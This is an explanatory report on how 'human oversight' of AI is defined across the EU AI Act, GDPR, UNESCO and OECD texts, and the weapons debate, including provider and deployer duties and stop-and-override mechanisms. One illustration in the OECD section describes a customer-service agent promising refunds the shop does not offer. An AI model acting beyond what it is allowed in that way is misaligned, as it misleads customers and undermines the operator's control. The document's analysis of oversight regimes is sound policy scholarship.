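# What "human oversight" means in international and national AI rules

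## What is human oversight of AI, and why does the phrase have several meanings?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who usually has the authority to change what the system does or its effects. This broad definition comes from *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) observes that human oversight is stressed in the European Union's AI Act, the AI Principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture), but that the major laws and guidelines do not define it as a distinct ability that people could develop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar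 of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, concludes that the field has no common understanding of what oversight is, who does it or how to set it up.

A system can therefore satisfy one requirement and fail another. Suppose a bank lets an AI system grant and refuse loans. A trained team monitors the refusals as they go out and can overturn any of them or shut the system down, but nobody approves each one. This is roughly the supervision that Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, the categories of AI to which the Act attaches its main duties. Yet every refusal the team leaves alone is still a decision "based solely on automated processing", which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts. If a loan officer instead reads every file and makes her own decision, with the system's score as one consideration,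 the concern behind Article 22 largely goes away. But the bank may still have nobody who would notice if the scores drifted over a year, or who could then stop the system. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this mismatch arises because the two articles require people in structurally different roles.

### Where the person stands

The usual terms for human oversight describe a person's position in relation to a loop, which in control engineering is the cycle in which a controller reads its sensors, acts on a process and reads the sensors again. The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel set up by the European Commission, use three such positions. In the usual strict sense, a human in the loop must act before each of the system's decisions or actions takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run and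 can intervene, but the system doesn't wait for approval. A human in command decides whether, when and for what purpose to use the system.

The expert group's wording, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, is looser than this. It defines a human in the loop as someone *able* to intervene in every decision cycle, and adds that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. Taken literally, this definition includes a person who could have intervened in every decision but never did. Under the group's definitions, a human on the loop can also intervene while engineers are designing the system, and a human in command also considers the system's economic, social, legal and ethical effects.

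Baum and Laux offer a clearer test, based on the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result without their contribution, and on the loop if they can stop or change a process that would otherwise run to its end. A well-known ten-step scale of automation shows how easily the two can be confused. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before going ahead. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but a human who does nothing blocks the action at level five and allows it at level six.

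A person can also have different oversight roles for different functions of the same machine, so asking whether a car "has a human in the loop" is useful only if the question specifies a function. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver must confirm each lane change and is therefore in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand. This is an example of what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the limits within which a system may act before it acts.

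Some writers prefer a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This is close to being in command, though command also includes the choice not to use the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the drawbacks of each position. Requiring a human to approve every decision gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest approach, and approval becomes a formality when the volume rises. Reviewing aggregate performance can handle high volume but finds harm to individuals late. The paper proposes combining these forms of oversight according to the stakes, keeping individual approval for transactions above a certain value or for vulnerable people.

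The expert group listed having a person in the loop as one way to achieve oversight, but Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer at all. They argue that someone who has to act for the process to work is part of that process, while an overseer stands outside it. They accept that one person may hold both roles, but say this creates a conflict of interest and reduces critical distance. Because they propose how people should use the words, and deliberately did not conduct a broad survey of how people do use them, their distinction cannot show what any given legislator meant. It does explain how a legislator who wants approval and a legislator who wants supervision can both write "human oversight" into a text and believe they agree.

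Two further meanings do not correspond to any position on the loop. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision afterwards and have it reconsidered. A human reviewer may become involved only when somebody outside the organisation that runs the system complains. Retained responsibility means that some person or company remains answerable for whatever the system did. It does not require anyone to watch or approve anything, and an organisation can meet it on paper by entering a name on a form. Gaube and colleagues warn about that outcome, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, and everyone else has the illusion of human control.

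### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source is the engineering of remote and automated machinery. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, especially when operators supervise a partly autonomous machine. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) presented the findings of nine specialists who had met for the US National Research Council. They defined supervisory control as a system in which human operators set the starting conditions, monitor, make occasional adjustments and receive information from a computer "that itself closes a control loop", as was already the case in power plants and modern aircraft. The specialists acknowledged that designers were "neophytes" at building such systems and that government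 and industry were adopting them regardless.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. Only monitoring and intervening take place while the machine runs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the five functions to present-day AI.

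The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, found problems with those two functions. She wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. But manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching is now a beginner, and must take control just when the plant is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do.

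The other task left to the operator is monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Her deepest objection is that the monitor "has been given an impossible task" if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. A person cannot check in real time whether a computer that decides better and faster is deciding correctly, and can only judge at some higher level whether the results look acceptable.

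The half-hour limit concerns people watching a display for rare signals, so it may not apply to a caseworker who reads one application after another. The argument about checking a superior decision-maker applies to AI much better, because it depends only on why the organisation bought the system. To improve oversight, Bainbridge recommended that operators practise on simulators and that computers make decisions by methods and at a speed the operators can follow, even if this reduces efficiency. For failures too fast for any person to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

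Data protection law approached human oversight from the perspective of the person affected by the decision. France's *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* prohibited governmental and private decisions involving an appraisal of human conduct from being based *solely* on automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality. The rule for courts omitted "solely", so judicial decisions of that kind could not be based on such processing at all. The Act also entitled people to know and dispute the data and logic behind results used against them, an early form of contestability.

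*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the French rule into Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the forerunner of Article 22 of the GDPR. When the European Commission drafted the provision, it feared that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no way to influence the outcome. It also feared that officials might give too much weight to a result with an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate their own responsibilities. The article applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Bygrave saw that its scope depended on that word. Read strictly, "solely" would leave the article with nothing to cover, since humans write every program. He took it to cover any case in which no person exercises real influence on the outcome, including a decision issued in an official's name when no one actively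 assessed what the computer produced. The later test of meaningful human involvement is based on the same distinction between really taking part in a decision and only signing it off.

The word "meaningful" came from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 a British government minister told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "entirely legal" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law and satisfied the rules of engagement. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British campaign group Article 36, compared the two statements. The group observed that nobody envisaged a weapon for which no human had set any parameters, so a promise of "human control"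 with no further content ruled out very little.

The group Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three elements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In the terms used above, this requires both a gate and retained responsibility for each attack. The group thought control would no longer be meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh consideration.

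The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before its meaning was settled. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations disarmament research institute, records that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks". They could then mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Philosophers later gave the phrase another sense. In the version that Baum and colleagues adopt, a system is under meaningful human control if its behaviour would change when the relevant human reasons changed, and if at least one person involved in its design or operation understands it and can bear moral responsibility. Neither condition requires anyone to approve a particular action.

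These traditions have now merged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the user of a current AI product inherits both the aviation operator's duty to prevent unintended harm and the military commander's duty to authorise consequential actions. It also notes that the user's clicks may serve as training data, a third sense of "human in the loop" that comes from machine learning. Engineers wanted human involvement to keep the process safe, data protection lawyers wanted it to give individuals a say in how institutions judged them, and arms campaigners wanted it so that someone would answer for a killing. Having a user click an approval button may do little to achieve any of these aims.

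### Agents, automation bias and the force of a text

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using outside tools, without a person approving each step. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a researcher. If she approved each reply, she would lose most of the benefit of using the agent.

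Automation bias is the tendency of people to rely too much on the output of an automated system. The Commission had raised the same concern about officials before it was known by this name. Article 14 of the AI Act expressly lists automation bias among the things an overseer must remain aware of.

The texts that call for oversight, which lawyers call instruments, also differ in force. A law binds those it applies to, and authorities or courts can enforce it. A treaty binds the states that join it, and it usually affects companies only through the national law that carries it out. A recommendation commits governments politically, but there is no legal penalty for ignoring it. A technical standard describes in detail how to do something and is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The EU has an intermediate kind, the harmonised standard. Once its reference appears in the EU's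 Official Journal, those who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding law.

Ideas about oversight move between these forms, and their legal force changes when they do. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) described the expert group's guidelines as non-binding and noted that existing legislation in many economic sectors did not specifically cover human oversight. The AI Act then made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. While the Act was still a draft, *The International Community's Need for Human Oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a contribution to the Michigan Journal of International Law, proposed a treaty modelled on the Act's list of what overseers must be able to do.

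### Six questions for any requirement

Knowing that an instrument requires human oversight tells a reader very little. To make oversight effective, Gaube and colleagues propose asking about its goals, its activities, the qualifications of the people who do it, the conditions under which it works, and what should happen where it cannot work. Comparing legal texts also means asking what legal consequences depend on oversight, and six questions show how the texts differ.

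1. Who oversees? It may be an operator at a screen, a manager, a public authority, or a reviewer who acts only on a complaint. They know different things and answer to different people.
2. What do they oversee? A single output, the behaviour of a system over months and the decision to use it at all are separate objects, and UNIDIR's complaint about the weapons debate was that speakers left this open.
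3. When do they do it? Oversight can come before the system runs, before each decision takes effect, during operation or afterwards.
4. With what power? The person may be able to approve, veto, correct or stop, or may only receive information. Bainbridge's operators had full power to take over, and often lacked the skill and the time to use it.
5. For whose benefit? The French legislators of 1978 had in mind the person whom the computer profiled. A company's own reviewer may mostly be protecting the company.
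6. What legal effect follows if oversight is present or absent? Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee breaches the law. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person's real participation takes the decision outside the rule, so that adding a human can reduce what the affected person is entitled to demand.

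## What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act divides human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a bank buys lending software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to find those people and equip them for the job. Article 86 gives a person affected by the deployer's decision the right to have the deployer explain it. The European Commission publishes the text of all three on its *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86* pages.

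### What the provider must build

The basic duty is in Article 14(1): providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them during use. A second AI system that checks the first may help, but it can't replace the person. The article does not define "effectively", though its later paragraphs partly explain it.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on training data and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore a backstop, and a provider should not count on an attentive employee to catch errors that better data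 would have prevented.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. In lending software, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows which facts lowered a score. A measure for the deployer might be to have a second employee re-examine a sample of refusals every week. The law allows "either one or both" types, so a provider may leave the practical work to the deployer, but it must identify the necessary measures before it sells the system.

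Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
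- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "a safe state" in point (e) matter for machines that act on the physical world. Cutting power to a medical pump during treatment would stop the pump, but perhaps not safely.

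The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to do these five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must therefore have information they can understand and controls that actually override or stop the system. They don't have to use those controls on any given occasion, or approve outputs before they take effect, so a system can comply even if its overseer has never intervened. Points (d) and (e) allow for systems that run this way, since a person can only reverse an output that already exists and only interrupt a system that is already running.

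Article 14 requires at least a human "on the loop". It also covers systems that only advise a person who makes every decision herself. She is already "in the loop", but the provider must still make sure that she can understand the advice and depart from it.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reads the article in much the same way in a non-binding guide for companies. It shares the expert group's reservations about intervening in every decision cycle, and adds a rule of thumb that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more demanding the checks and governance around it must be. In the guide's main example, an insulin pump misreads a patient's blood because of a physical fault, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor supervising the prescription. The natural remedy would be for a doctor to approve every dose, which is the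 kind of intervention AESIA has reservations about, and Article 14 doesn't require it. An overseer who could notice the faulty readings and stop the pump would satisfy the article, though she might act too late to protect the patient.

Paragraph 5 does require human approval for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a camera at a stadium entrance flags a visitor as someone with a ban, the guards must wait for both checks before turning him away. This puts two humans in the loop, but only for the identification. The stadium remains free to decide how it responds to a confirmed match.

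The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are among the most likely uses of the technology, so national legislators can remove the check from many of the cases it would otherwise cover. The rest of Article 14 still applies. Article 26(10) adds other safeguards for police searches of recorded footage. The police must ask a judicial authority, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding, for permission beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are using the system to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. They also may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

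### Whom the deployer must put in charge

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is because a stop button is of little use if the employee responsible for it doesn't understand the system or fears the consequences of pressing it.

Deployers largely decide how to arrange oversight, since Article 26(3) preserves their freedom to organise their resources when they carry out the measures the provider has indicated. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of overseers, a maximum number of outputs for each, or a guaranteed time for review. An overseer with far too much to watch could hardly have "the necessary support", but a regulator would have to argue this from those general words. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals,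 describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Such a chart is at best evidence of authority, and doesn't show whether the person named on it has had any training or has ever overridden anything.

Deployers must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think even correct use may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which makes it possible to find patterns that no single output would reveal. Banks meet the monitoring requirement by complying with the governance requirements of financial services law, but they must still assign competent overseers.

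In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed the Act's AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change Article 26(2), so the overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

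### Is awareness of automation bias an enforceable duty?

Point (b) of the five abilities, awareness of automation bias, is unusual in a law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and finds nothing in the legislative history to explain why this is the only bias the Act mentions. The clause was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on automation bias and warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases, but the recitals of the final Act no longer contain this reasoning. Article 14 has no clause on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust automated advice more than one should, which leads overseers to override correct outputs.

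Laux and Ruschemeier object to Article 14 placing the duty on providers. It does so because the Act follows European product safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product. But automation bias occurs among the deployer's employees, whose caseloads and managers the provider may never have seen. A provider can put a warning on the screen, for example, but it can't stop a bank from rewarding its staff for speed.

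They also doubt that anyone could prove a violation. To show that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator needs some idea of what the overseer would have decided without the bias. Later events sometimes provide this, as when a biopsy contradicts a scan. But when a loan or job application is rejected, there may be no correct answer to compare the decision with.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, not to prevent it, so these objections are not decisive. A regulator can check compliance without proving that anybody was biased, by looking at whether the instructions describe the problem, whether the interface shows which outputs are doubtful, and whether the provider tested either of these on real users. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions and use trained overseers. AESIA lists "forced error" as an awareness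 measure. If this means planting mistakes for the overseer to find, as the name suggests, it would also make bias easier to prove, because whoever plants a mistake knows the right answer.

So the duty looks enforceable, but it requires little. A provider could argue that it had complied by adding a paragraph to the manual and a banner that overseers soon stop noticing. A regulator could act against a provider that had done nothing, but would find it much harder to act against one that had taken ineffective measures. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for the result. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias as a risk in its own right, instead of only requiring awareness of it.

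### What the affected person can ask for

Overseers protect people who may never know that an AI system played a part in their case. Article 26(11) partly addresses this by requiring deployers of the systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Separate rules apply to the police.

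Article 86 gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The last condition is easy to meet because it depends on the person's own view. The decision need not be fully automated, so a loan applicant still has the right to an explanation when a loan officer reads the file and gives weight to the score. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

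Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, notes that the right in Article 86 does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity supply. EU or national law can restrict the right further, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right.

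Article 86 also does not oblige the deployer to reconsider a decision after explaining it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which sets out the position of the European consumer organisations, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But a refused borrower who learns that an outdated address lowered her score has to seek a remedy elsewhere. She can complain to the market surveillance authority if she has grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act, but the authority's job is to enforce the Act, not to decide whether she should have had the loan.

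### Which systems fall under these duties

All of these duties depend on whether a system is classified as high-risk. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and has to pass a third-party assessment. Or its intended purpose may be one of the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Credit-assessment software, for example, is high-risk if it scores private borrowers but not if it assesses only companies from their balance sheets. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so most have no Article 14 duty.

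Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Classification depends on what the system is for. The law requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so having that oversight can't change the classification. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if an HR manager signs off on the final hire.

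Human involvement can still matter indirectly, because what people do around a system may help to show that the system's own task is limited enough for the exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption covers Annex III systems that meet at least one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for an assessment or improving work that a person has already completed. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies, and the provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market.

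Under the draft, the European Commission would assess several linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This expressly includes agentic systems. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third drafts a shortlist. The whole arrangement would be high-risk because the agents together select candidates, even if the provider could describe the first as a clerical aid. A function can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the assessment of an individual case.

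The other passage concerns systems with many possible uses. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising suggests the opposite. A general-purpose agent could therefore become high-risk because of its sales material. The high-risk rules would then cover many products whose makers probably don't think of them as recruitment or credit tools.

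Article 14 does not apply to an agent outside the high-risk category, however autonomous it is and whatever accounts or files it can reach. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers a researcher's correspondence. This agent would normally fall outside the category if its provider had described its purpose narrowly. The general AI literacy duty would still apply, but nobody would have to give the researcher a stop button.

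A deployer can also turn such an agent into a high-risk system by giving it a new purpose, such as sorting job applicants. The deployer then takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A deployer that ignores such a restriction may therefore have to build oversight into software it can't inspect.

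These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that they missed their original deadline of February 2026. In July, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described the text as a draft, open for comment until 23 July and awaiting formal adoption. Guidance on Article 14 is a separate project. In the draft, the Commission promised further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. The Omnibus requires these to cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, among other subjects, but sets no date for that part.

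### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Parliament and the Council signed the amending law, the Omnibus, on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

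Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the exemption applies to a type and model, not to each individual copy. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool to new customers for years without meeting Article 14, provided it doesn't significantly alter the design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

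For some products, the oversight duty may come from a different law. Under the Omnibus, the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit Article 14 and neighbouring articles where sectoral law already provides equal or better protection.

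The start date of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear, and the Omnibus does not resolve it. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter. Formally, then, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that Austria's Sozialministerium had given consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market also refers to the whole Act, not just the postponed sections. A deployer could use both points to refuse an explanation in the meantime. An applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

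### The six questions applied to the Act

1. **Who oversees?** One or more people whom the deployer assigns, usually its own employees. The Act requires competence but not independence, so an overseer may report to the same manager whose targets the system helps to meet.
2. **What do they oversee?** The system's operation and its individual outputs. An overseer can decline to use the system in a particular situation. Whether the organisation should use it at all is a matter for management, and Article 14 gives the overseer no say in it.
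3. **When?** While the system is in use, with tools that the provider designed beforehand. A person must act before an output has consequences only for remote biometric identification.
4. **With what power?** Article 14 supplies the technical means to override and stop, and Article 26 the authority to use them. If an employee needs a director's permission to press the stop button, the provider may have complied and the deployer probably hasn't.
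5. **For whose benefit?** For anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system puts at risk. These people have no right to call on the overseer. What they have is the explanation and the complaint to the authority.
6. **What legal effect follows?** Once the rules apply, the provider is in breach if people cannot effectively oversee its system, and the deployer is in breach if it has no suitable overseers. Different authorities may pursue the two. The Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, while a customer that deploys such a system answers to a national authority. Having an overseer earns no exemption from the Act's other duties.

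## What do UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the weapons talks ask for?

The AI Act puts duties directly on companies, but the main international texts on AI work mostly through governments, which decide how far to turn them into national rules. UNESCO and the OECD have each issued a recommendation. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty. The parties to a United Nations weapons convention have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. UNESCO's text, which states apply voluntarily, contains the strictest demand for a human decision. Governments removed comparable demands while working on texts that might one day bind them.

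### UNESCO: responsibility, public oversight and the last decision

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, has two short paragraphs under the heading "Human oversight and determination". Its strictest provision is in a separate paragraph on proportionality.

Under paragraph 35, governments should make sure that people can always trace ethical and legal responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", whatever goes wrong and at whatever point in a system's life. Paragraph 68 adds that AI systems should not have legal personality, so a company could not escape a claim by arguing that its software was the liable party. The responsible party can still be a company, since a company is a legal entity. If an AI system wrongly stops a family's benefits, this requirement of retained responsibility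 is met as long as the agency or its supplier has to answer for the mistake, even if no employee looked at the case.

The same paragraph concludes that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. Later paragraphs describe what this could involve. Governments that acquire AI for uses such as policing, welfare or health care should arrange for oversight authorities to monitor its social and economic effects. Public authorities should assess whether adopting AI is appropriate, and prohibit uses that would violate the state's human rights obligations. Impact assessments should provide for external review and, where appropriate, be open to the public. The overseer in Article 14 of the AI Act has a much narrower job. A benefits office could have a careful overseer for its fraud-detection software without ever having to publicly defend its choice to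 profile claimants.

Final human determination comes from paragraph 26, under which it "should apply" to decisions that are understood to have an effect that is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or that may involve life and death. This is the only one of UNESCO's ideas that puts a person in the loop. "Determination" suggests a positive decision, so a system that acts unless someone vetoes it within thirty seconds would not seem to qualify, since it would act even if that person were looking away.

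The category of grave decisions is wide. "Difficult to reverse" would cover taking a child from its parents, demolishing a house or deleting the only copy of a clinic's records. The category's boundaries are also unclear. For example, a bank can reverse a mortgage refusal a week later, but by then the house may belong to someone else. The paragraph depends on how people understand the decision, but it leaves open whose understanding counts.

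The Recommendation also sets no conditions for the quality of the determination. Its text does not require the final decision-maker to have the competence, training and authority that the AI Act requires of overseers, so an official who confirms two hundred deportation orders a day with a click has arguably made the final determination in each case.

Under paragraph 36, people may sometimes rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" and may cede control in limited contexts, provided that ceding it remains a human choice. "As a rule", they should not cede life-and-death decisions. That wording allows exceptions, but the Recommendation names none and gives no procedure for granting them.

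Some exceptions are easy to accept, such as an implanted defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds. If a doctor had to confirm each shock, the patient could die waiting. For the same reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic responses to very fast failures in process plants. But a defence ministry could also cite speed to justify an exception, first for a system that shoots down incoming missiles and then for a drone that has lost its radio link to the operator.

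The exceptions are also hard to reconcile with paragraph 26, which doesn't include the qualifier "as a rule". If a human must make the final determination in every life-and-death matter, a machine can't make any of them. The defibrillator could be said to comply because the doctor who implanted it and chose its settings made the final determination in advance. But this replaces a decision about each case with a single decision about all future cases, and a government could use the same reasoning to avoid individual approval almost anywhere. It is probably better to read the exceptions more narrowly, as justified only if waiting for a person would itself cause the harm. If efficacy alone were enough, the rule on life and death would exclude nothing, because paragraph 36 already treats efficacy as the ordinary reason for using AI.

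Under the Recommendation, people should be able to learn the reasons for any decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct the decision". Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to such a review. However, a borrower who is refused a loan can invoke Article 86 against the bank, while she can't enforce UNESCO's provisions until her country puts them into law.

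### The OECD: from determination to oversight

The OECD's member countries adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Several non-members have also endorsed them. The Principles address "AI actors", a term that includes the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI systems.

In the 2019 version of the OECD AI Principles, Principle 1.2 called on AI actors to implement safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The 2024 version replaced this with "capacity for human agency and oversight", and added that the safeguards should address misuse and uses outside the system's intended purpose.

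A capacity for human determination means that a person is able to decide the matter. Oversight means that a person supervises something else that decides or acts, while agency is a broader idea about people's ability to make their own informed choices. The European Commission's expert group had named one of its requirements "Human agency and oversight" in 2019, so the revision moved the OECD's wording closer to the EU's and further from UNESCO's. The change may matter little in practice, because both versions ask only for a *capacity*, which an organisation can have and never use, and both offer it as an example of a safeguard ("such as"), not as something every system must have.

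The other change in 2024 was more concrete. Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, now calls for mechanisms to safely override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent starts promising refunds that the shop doesn't offer. An employee can override a particular promise, engineers can repair the agent, and management can withdraw it. Article 14 of the AI Act covers overriding and also an emergency stop, but it doesn't give the overseer the power to retire the system permanently. The OECD's clause doesn't mention a person, so automatic shutdown software could provide the mechanism, whereas Article 14 requires natural persons.

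The Principles qualify these demands by asking for mechanisms for overriding and decommissioning "as appropriate", and for safeguards under Principle 1.2 that suit the context. This is sensible for a spam filter, which doesn't need anyone standing by to switch it off. But the organisation that runs the system judges what is appropriate, and the Principles give no authority the power to overrule it.

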